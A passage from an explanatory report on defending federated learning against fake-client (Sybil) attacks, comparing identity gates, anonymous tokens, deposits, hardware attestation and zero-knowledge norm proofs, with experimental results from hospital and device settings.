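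5. The register accepts hashes only from authorised hospitals, and the server combines only the updates that match an accepted hash.

An attacker can create any number of blockchain addresses but cannot contribute from any of them without a credential. The issuer can revoke a hospital's credential, after which the register rejects that hospital's updates.

### The gate against other defences

The researchers compared this identity gate with defences that examine the updates. They trained a small network on MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records, to predict which patients died during their stay. The data covered 546,028 admissions of 223,452 adults, and 2.16% of admissions ended in death. They divided the records among ten simulated hospitals. In one of the random divisions, the hospitals had between 8,653 and 105,576 admissions each, with death rates from 0.11% to 10.5%.

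All ten hospitals took part in each of 50 rounds. From round 10, the researchers added 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils, which made up 17% to 60% of all participants. Each Sybil claimed to have as much data as an average hospital. The results are AUC scores averaged over three to five runs, and random guessing scores 0.5. Hospitals that trained alone averaged 0.852, so a federation that scores below this is worse than training alone.

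In the simplest attack, all the Sybils sent the same random update. Plain averaging fell to 0.826 with two Sybils and 0.568 with five. Median reached 0.892 with five but only 0.500 with ten. Trimmed Mean and Krum, which selects the single update closest to its neighbours, fell below 0.5 with ten.

Norm clipping withstood slightly more Sybils. The server shrank any update longer than the round's median norm to that norm, and the Sybils' updates were much longer than the honest ones. With ten Sybils among 20 participants, the two middle norms were the largest honest one and the smallest Sybil one. The program used the smaller of the two as the median, so the model still scored 0.880. With 15 Sybils among 25 participants, the median norm belonged to a Sybil, and the score fell to 0.435.

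FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients with similar updates, scored about 0.888 however many identical Sybils took part, even when they made up 60% of participants. An adaptive attack defeated it. Each Sybil added its own random noise, of relative size σ, to the shared update. The expected similarity between two Sybils is then about

1 / (1 + σ²)

This is 0.99 for σ = 0.1, 0.92 for σ = 0.3 and 0.5 for σ = 1. At σ = 1, the Sybils resembled one another less than the honest hospitals did, so FoolsGold penalised the hospitals instead. Five Sybils had about a third of the total weight in round 10 and all of it by round 26, and the model scored 0.464.

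The same noise made the Sybils easier for Krum to reject, because their updates were no longer close together. With ten Sybils at σ = 1, Krum scored 0.897. An attacker therefore has to know which defence the server uses. The researchers left out FoolsGold's option to compare only the most influential parameters, which had stopped a similar trick in Fung and colleagues' tests, so the full version of FoolsGold might have done better.

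In a third attack, each Sybil trained normally on 5,000 records drawn from an honest hospital's data, with the outcomes reversed. An attacker with only fake clients would lack such data. The scores were:

| Defence | 5 Sybils (33%) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed Mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
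| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity gate with plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

Scores far below 0.5 mean the model had learned the reversed outcomes and ranked patients who survived as more likely to die. FoolsGold succeeded because the Sybils' updates were again similar to one another.

With the identity gate, the model scored about 0.87 under every attack, almost the same as with no attack. FoolsGold and the robust rules often scored slightly higher, which the researchers attribute to plain averaging getting worse over many rounds. When they combined the gate with Median, the model scored 0.893 whether there were 5, 10 or 15 identical Sybils.

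### What the experiment assumes

The gate was certain to block the Sybils if the software worked, because none of them had a credential and the researchers assumed that the issuer was honest and had kept its signing key safe. They acknowledge that the result holds "by construction". They also assumed that the cryptography was secure, the blockchain was reliable and the server followed the rules.

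The experiment tested the software. The register rejected all 15,785 hashes that Sybils submitted during training. In separate tests, it also rejected forged, expired and revoked credentials, and a credential that belonged to another participant.

The comparison didn't measure how often a real issuer would approve a fictitious hospital. If an attacker got credentials for ten of them, the gate would admit them all, and plain averaging could again fall to 0.250. The comparison favours the gate because it tested the other defences against attacks on their weak points but included no attack on the issuer, which is the gate's weak point.

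Two genuine hospitals that sent harmful updates did more damage than the single one described earlier. When the two largest reversed their labels, the gate with plain averaging scored 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204 in three runs. With Median, the mean score was 0.893. The researchers therefore recommend combining the gate with a robust rule.

The researchers note that if the hospitals trust one operator, ordinary digital certificates checked by the server would exclude the Sybils equally well without a blockchain, at negligible cost. The blockchain gives every member a record of admissions that the operator can't alter. At the fees the researchers assumed, a round with ten hospitals costs about $28 on Ethereum's main network and $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

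For a cross-device system such as the English Gboard model, which received roughly 56 million contributions, even the lower price of 1.4 cents per update would add up to about $790,000.

### Anonymous tokens for phones

A service with millions of phones can't vet each owner the way a consortium vets a hospital. Systems that let clients join and leave freely are inherently susceptible to Sybil attacks, according to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024). Requiring users to identify themselves would help, but it would also let the operator link each person to their contributions.

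Anonymous tokens are meant to limit each client without identifying it. The best-known design is Privacy Pass, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. IETF's *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2023) separates the party that checks a client, called the attester, from the issuer of the tokens and the server that accepts them. In federated learning, the process could work like this:

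1. The attester, perhaps the phone's manufacturer, checks that the phone is genuine and hasn't used up its allowance.
2. The phone creates a random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer, which signs it.
3. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number that the issuer has never seen.
4. The phone sends this token with its update. The server checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the token before.

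The server learns that some approved phone sent the update, but not which one. The protection against fakes depends entirely on the attester. According to an older IETF draft, attesters can count the tokens each client has received, and the original Privacy Pass gave tokens to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. A CAPTCHA would add little to the price of a fake client, but a limit on tokens per attested phone would force the attacker to buy phones.

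Tokens also need an expiry date. Suppose each phone receives one token every six days, the interval at which Google let phones contribute to the English Gboard model. Over 85 days, an attacker with 5,000 phones could save up about 75,000 tokens. If the tokens never expired, the attacker could use them all near the end of training, when each round has only 6,500 places. The server could prevent this by accepting each token only during the period for which it was issued.

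If the phone had a single credential with a fixed number of uses, it wouldn't have to fetch a new token every time. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a credential of this kind, and the server can't link its uses to one another. Each use is also bound to public information that the application chooses, so a server could presumably allow one contribution per phone in each six-day period.

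The IETF working group stopped work on this design in July 2026, according to the history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The group couldn't develop an attractive version that would keep a client's uses unlinkable even against quantum computers, and chose to focus on alternatives that could. Another IETF draft proposes Anonymous Credit Tokens, which add immediate revocation and limits that can vary with the user, device or level of risk.

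### The IETF's advice on Sybils

The IETF is also developing a standard for collecting statistics from many devices without seeing any individual's data. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two servers, so that neither can read a client's contribution without the other's cooperation. The servers can still check that each contribution is valid, such as by confirming that it falls within a permitted range.

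A contribution can pass a validity check and still be false. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a survey of people's heights that accepts only values from 80 to 250 cm. An attacker can still submit many false heights within that range. If 1,000 honest people have an average height of 170 cm and 100 fake clients each report 250 cm, the average rises to about 177 cm. Fake clients can also fill so much of a batch that too few honest people remain to hide one another's data.

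The draft lists three defences against Sybils:

- The operator can authenticate clients and limit how often each one contributes.
- A proxy can remove identifying details, such as network addresses, before the contributions reach the servers.
- Differential privacy can limit what an attacker learns about honest users.

Only authentication limits the number of false contributions, and the draft doesn't require it. Geoghegan and colleagues consider it practical when users log in or when devices have a built-in identity, but they see no obvious way to authenticate users of a widely distributed app that has no login. Where authentication is possible, they suggest attaching a Privacy Pass token to each contribution so that both servers can check it independently.

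### Caps, deposits and reputation

An operator who can't verify identities can still slow an attacker down by capping new registrations. Suppose a service has a million genuine clients and admits 1,000 new ones a day. If fakes took every place for 85 days, no genuine newcomer could join during that time, but the fakes would still make up only 7.8% of all clients. However, if genuine clients are available 5% of the time and fakes are always available, the 85,000 fakes would outnumber the 50,000 genuine clients available at any moment.

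A cap on new clients in each round would work better at first. If at most 5 of the 100 clients in a round could be new, newly registered fakes would never exceed 5% of the round. The attacker could get around this by registering early and waiting until the fakes no longer counted as new. Such a limit slows the attacker without restricting the total number of identities, as in Douceur's result on tests at different times.

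Deposits make fake clients expensive only if the server can catch them. With a deposit of $10 per client, an attacker would have to put down $50,000 for 5,000 fakes. If the server caught none of them, the attacker would get the full $50,000 back after 85 days and lose only about $580 in interest, at 5% a year.

Mistakes would also cost honest users money. In the earlier example of a detector that catches 4,950 fakes and wrongly flags 10,000 genuine clients, the attacker would lose $49,500 and honest users would lose $100,000. Companies in a consortium might accept that risk, but few people would pay a deposit to help improve a phone keyboard.

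Reputation schemes give more influence to clients that have behaved well. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* objects that new honest members start with no reputation, and that a patient attacker can build one up before attacking. An attacker can also build up the reputations of many fake clients at the same time, so preparing 5,000 takes no longer than preparing one.

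### Identity against anonymity

Anonymous tokens limit how often a client can contribute, but they prevent the server from using some other defences. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft about automated visitors to websites, explains that anonymous authentication doesn't work with controls that depend on knowing who is misbehaving, and therefore doesn't support lists of banned clients. For the same reason, a federated learning server that used unlinkable tokens couldn't ban a fake client it had caught, keep reputation scores or run FLDetector, which needs each client's previous updates.

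With secure aggregation, a server could require users to log in and still see only the sum of their updates. The server would still learn who took part, which can be sensitive. For instance, if an app for people with a particular illness trained a model, the list of participants would reveal who had the illness.

Geoghegan and colleagues describe a proxy that authenticates each client and forwards its encrypted contribution to the servers without the identifying details. The proxy can enforce a limit for each client, but it can't read the contributions. This arrangement protects users only as long as the proxy's operator doesn't share its records with the servers.

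Hospitals need anonymity less, because they are public institutions and a credential that names a hospital doesn't identify its patients. A consortium can therefore keep a full history for each member, ban those that misbehave and use all the detectors that need past updates, unless it uses secure aggregation.

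## Verifying that an update came from real training

A client with a valid credential and a genuine phone can still send an update that did not come from training. To rule this out, the operator needs evidence about the update itself. Hardware on the device can sign a record of the training run, or the client can send a cryptographic proof that its update meets some condition, usually a limit on its size. The server can check such a proof even when secure aggregation hides the update.

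### Sentinel: a signed record of the training run

Some clients' devices also have trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas of a processor that Google uses on its servers. Code inside a TEE can hold keys and data that even a compromised operating system can't read or change.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, use a TEE to monitor training. Their system, Sentinel, is meant for military and other critical devices. The training program runs outside the TEE, and only a recorder runs inside it:

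1. The operator adds instructions to the training program that report its steps to the recorder.
2. At the start of a round, the server sends the client the global model and a random challenge that is valid only for that round.
3. The program makes the learning rate, the batch size and the loaded dataset read-only. As it trains, the recorder logs every function call, return and branch, and every instruction that changes the weights, gradients or loss.
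4. The TEE signs a hash of the log, the update and the challenge.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the log with the path that the program should have taken. It also checks that the read-only values stayed the same and that the weights changed only through the normal training steps.

The server averages only the updates that pass verification. An MPAF update would fail because the fake client has no training log to send with it. An emulator would also lack the key to sign a log.

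Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients training on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some attackers diverted the program to a malicious training step, and others replaced the finished update. In the eight tests of backdoor attacks, the backdoor never worked against Sentinel. It worked at least 97.8% of the time against Krum and between 0.1% and 49.5% of the time against FLTrust. This is unsurprising, since both kinds of attack break rules that Sentinel checks directly. The researchers also claim that Sentinel had the highest accuracy under untargeted attacks, but in three of the eight untargeted tests, all on CIFAR-10, at least one other defence was more accurate.

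They measured the cost on Raspberry Pi boards, which are small, cheap computers. The table shows the cost of one pass over 256 training examples:

| Model and data | Time without recorder | Time with recorder | Size of report | Server's checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, CIFAR-10 | 15.2 s | 18.2 s | 119 KB | 6.2 ms |
| Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 2.1 s | 2.4 s | 16 KB | 2.7 ms |
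| Text network, film reviews | 19.1 s | 20.9 s | 10 KB | 2.1 ms |

Across all the tests, the recorder added 9% to 20% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. Checking 6,500 reports of the largest kind, enough for one of Gboard's bigger rounds, would take a server about 40 seconds.

Sentinel is harder to use on other people's phones. It relies on privileged system code to protect the recorded variables, and an ordinary app developer doesn't control that code. The server also needs to see each client's update to check the signature, so the published design would need changes to work with secure aggregation. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker breaks in through software, and they don't claim to stop someone who tampers with the hardware, as the owner of a phone farm could.

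### SHeRAA-FL: scoring clients before they train

In *Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications*, Ariffin (2025) combines weaker hardware evidence with other checks. The system, SHeRAA-FL, is for organisations that jointly train a model to recognise types of network traffic. Its clients are devices such as routers and firewalls.

In Ariffin's design, each client has a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and hashes. Ariffin chose TPMs because they are common in ordinary computers, but acknowledges that they protect only stored data. Training takes place in ordinary memory, so the server can check which program a client has but gets no record of what the program did.

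The server first compares each client with a fixed list of identities, network addresses and certificates, and removes any that don't match. It then gives the others a trust score:

| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| The training program is unmodified | 15 |
| The client has the fewest running processes or open ports in its organisation | 5 |
| The data contains no suspected backdoor pattern | 5 |
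| A small test model trained on the client's data is the best in the organisation | 10 |
| The test model is not the best, but its F1-score (a measure of accuracy) is above 60% | 5 |

In each organisation, the client with the highest score combines the other clients' updates, and a global server averages the results from all the organisations. A client with a modified program must either hand its data to its organisation's top-scoring client or leave. If it hands over the data, a trusted client does the training instead.

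If some updates make the model fail on several types of traffic, the clients that sent them share 10% of the total aggregation weight. If none do, clients with trust scores below the median share 20%. In the second round, the system also tries six aggregation rules and keeps the one that gives the most accurate model.

Ariffin tested the system with six clients, up to four of them malicious. Without an attack, its accuracy was 91.3%. The table shows the accuracy with four attackers:

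| Attack | FedAvg | Krum | Weighted averaging | SHeRAA-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabel all the data | 4.7% | 0.4% | 82.4% | 86.4% |
| Set all the weights to zero | 46.2% | 40.8% | 85.3% | 90.3% |
| Reverse the gradients | 31.0% | 90.7% | 31.0% | 91.2% |

Ariffin gave weighted averaging an unrealistic advantage by telling the server which clients were malicious. A backdoor planted by four attackers failed in all five attempts against SHeRAA-FL but succeeded in 40% to 80% of attempts against the other methods. Without an attack, SHeRAA-FL took about 25% longer to train than the other methods and used 19% more memory.

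These results provide little evidence about fake clients. Ariffin ran all six clients on one computer with a simulated TPM for only three rounds, and the attackers were already on the approved list. SHeRAA-FL would rely on that list to keep outsiders out, so it works mainly as an identity check against fake clients. The attestation also can't detect mislabelled data, because mislabelling changes neither the program nor the stored hashes, so the server uses its own test data to detect it.

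The trust scores can also fail when most clients are malicious. Suppose four attackers score 20 and two honest clients score 35. The median is then 20, so no client scores below it and all six get equal weight, unless the check for failing traffic types catches the attackers.

### Proving the size of a hidden update

A client can prove facts about its update without special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets it convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to enforce norm limits under secure aggregation.

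The client first commits to its update. For each parameter w, it picks a secret random number r and sends

C = gʷ · hʳ

Here g and h are public elements of a group in which it is very hard to work backwards from C to w. The client can't find a different w that fits the same C. If the server multiplies two clients' commitments, it gets a commitment to the sum of their parameters, so it can add up updates it can't read. The client also sends gʳ. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) explains that this lets the server check that the random numbers add up to the total it uses to unmask the sum.

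The client then proves either that every parameter lies within a permitted range or that the norm of the whole update is below a limit B. To prove the norm bound, it also commits to the square of each parameter and proves that the squares add up to less than B².

The client must still prove that each parameter is small, because the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. If the prime were only 101, a client could send the update (10, 1). The squares add up to 101, which counts as 0, so an update of length about 10 would appear to have length 0.

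These proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For a model with 262,000 parameters, Lycklama and colleagues found that creating a norm proof took 157 seconds on a powerful computer and 514 seconds on a weak one. Each client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update, and the server spent about 20 seconds checking each client. Computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so for a model the size of Gboard's in 2019, the weaker client would need about 46 minutes per round and would upload about 400 MB.

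To check only the range of each parameter, the server can test a random sample, which it chooses after the clients have committed. If at least 0.5% of the parameters are too large, a sample of about 3,700 misses them all with a probability of only one in 100 million. The table shows how long a training round took with 48 clients:

| Model | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | All ranges checked | Sample checked |
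|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10, small | 62,000 | 2 s | 251 s | 38 s |
| CIFAR-10, large | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s (estimate) | 131 s |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s (estimate) | 1,114 s |

Sampling would catch the original MPAF, which makes nearly every parameter enormous. It could miss an attack that changes only a few parameters, and it doesn't work for norm proofs, because an attacker can exploit the wraparound with a single oversized parameter.

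### What happens when a proof fails

*EIFFeL* (2021) presents a more flexible system that can enforce any check on hidden updates and remove those that fail. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, it trained an MNIST model as accurately as if there had been no attack, taking 2.4 seconds per round. But each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, so with 1,000 clients, each would do about 100 times as much work per round. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, consider this infeasible for mobile devices.

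*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reduced the computing time per client to less than 80 seconds for updates with 250,000 parameters. One version of ACORN abandons the round when it detects a cheating client, and the other finds the cheaters and removes their updates.

A system that abandons a round when it detects cheating is a poor choice against fake clients. If 1% of the available clients are fake, 63% of rounds with 100 clients contain at least one, and any fake client could stop its round by cheating, without getting a harmful update accepted.

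Removing cheaters takes more messages. According to Ma and colleagues, the version of ACORN that does this needs 9 to 13 exchanges between the server and the clients to add up the updates of 1,000 clients. Their own system, Armadillo, always needs three:

| System | Response to a cheating client | Exchanges per training round |
|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Removes its update | 4 |
| RoFL | Abandons the round | 6 |
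| ACORN, detection only | Abandons the round | 7 |
| ACORN, with removal | Removes its update | 9 to 13 with 1,000 clients |
| Armadillo | Removes its update | 3 |

Fewer exchanges save time because the server must wait for slow phones at each one. Armadillo requires about 1.6 times as much computation per client as the comparable version of ACORN, but Ma and colleagues report that it can produce a sum up to 8.9 times as fast. They tested it on updates with up to about 16,000 parameters and regard very large models as out of scope.

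Armadillo also depends on there being few malicious clients. A committee of randomly chosen clients helps the server decrypt the sum, and with the researchers' settings it must have more than

255 / (1 − δ − 3η)

members, where δ is the share of the committee that drops out and η the share that is malicious. If both are 5%, 319 members are enough, and Ma and colleagues use 512. At the 16.7% malicious share in the main PoisonedFL experiments, the committee would need about 567. Above roughly 32%, no committee would be large enough. An attacker who can register unlimited fakes could therefore break the proof system itself, so the operator still has to control who joins.

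### Why a size limit doesn't limit the number of fakes

A proof of an update's size does not show that the update came from training. A fake client can choose random signs, scale the update to just under the limit, and truthfully prove that it complies. The proof gives the server the same protection as norm clipping, which both MPAF and PoisonedFL defeated on CIFAR-10 in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

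Suppose that 100 of 1,100 clients are fake, the server uses FedAvg, and no update may be longer than 1. If all the fakes push in the same direction, they move the model by

100 × 1 / 1,100 ≈ 0.09

in each round. Over 200 rounds that adds up to about 18, if nothing pushes back. With 500 fakes and the same 1,000 genuine clients, the figures are 0.33 per round and 67 in total, although every update still obeys the limit.

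Honest updates counteract the fakes, but only weakly if they point in unrelated directions. In that case, 1,000 honest updates of length 1 would typically move the model by only √1,000 / 1,100, or about 0.03, a third as far as the 100 fakes. The fakes' advantage is smaller when honest updates agree more.

Lycklama and colleagues suggest setting the limit at 1.5 times the median norm that clients report, so that it stays close to the size of honest updates throughout training. This works only while most clients in the round are honest, because a majority of fake clients could raise the limit by reporting large norms.

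A limit on the size (norm) of each update stops one client from taking over the model by itself. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, a single client selected in one round could plant a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 or 100, and such a limit prevented this.

### Honest training on false data

Even perfect evidence that a client ran the right program does not prove that its data is real. Sentinel stops a program from changing the dataset after loading it, but a fake client can load invented data, run every training step correctly, and produce a report that passes.

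Such a client is limited to data poisoning, like a phone that runs the genuine app, so it can't add DarkFed's penalties to the training objective. It can still mislabel examples, or train on altered images as the Sybils do in Zhu and colleagues' attack. If the server gives more weight to clients with more data, the client can also invent a very large dataset.

Lycklama and colleagues compared attackers who only changed their data with attackers who wrote their own updates, both under a norm limit. The first kind achieved at least 60% of the second kind's backdoor accuracy. To make the model misread common inputs, such as reading 7s as 1s, both needed many clients. On handwritten digits, the backdoor almost never worked when at most 6.6% of clients in each round were malicious, but worked more than half the time at 26.7%.

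Rare inputs are much easier to attack because few honest clients have data that would correct the model. With one malicious client among the 30 in each round, the model misread half of the European-style 7s, which have a bar through the stem, as 1s after 75 rounds. On CIFAR-10, with one malicious client among the 40 in each round, the model classified half of a particular airline's planes as trucks after 500 rounds. The limit didn't prevent either attack, and attackers who only changed their data had similar success.

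Lycklama and colleagues consider this a minor risk in practice, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to be selected so consistently, which in a large system means hijacking hundreds of thousands of devices. This reasoning is weaker for fake clients that are always available. In the earlier example, 5,000 of them made up 9.1% of each round, even with a million genuine phones in the system.

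The server would also need evidence of where the training data came from. A camera could perhaps sign its pictures, but someone could still point it at a screen. No hardware check on a keyboard can establish whether a person meant what they typed.

### Phones, connected devices and institutions

On phones, proving that an update is within a size limit is practical only for small models. Such proofs are most useful where secure aggregation prevents the server from clipping updates itself. Attested training would need the cooperation of whoever controls the phone's system software. Google's newer Gboard system computes the updates on its own servers, so clients don't have to prove that they did the training, but they can still upload invented data.

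Sentinel is better suited to connected devices that one organisation builds or manages, such as a fleet of sensors, because the operator can install the recorder and register each device's key. The added training time is modest for a device on mains power but may matter for one on a battery. Cheap cameras and routers without a suitable TEE can't use Sentinel, and it doesn't protect against physical tampering, which is a risk for devices in public places.

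Institutions can use the widest range of checks. They have capable computers, and a system like EIFFeL is practical for ten hospitals because each would do about a hundredth of the work it would do in a group of 100. For a consortium that vets its members, the main remaining risk is a genuine member with bad data or a compromised computer. Attested training can catch some software tampering, but the consortium still needs a robust aggregation rule to handle bad data.
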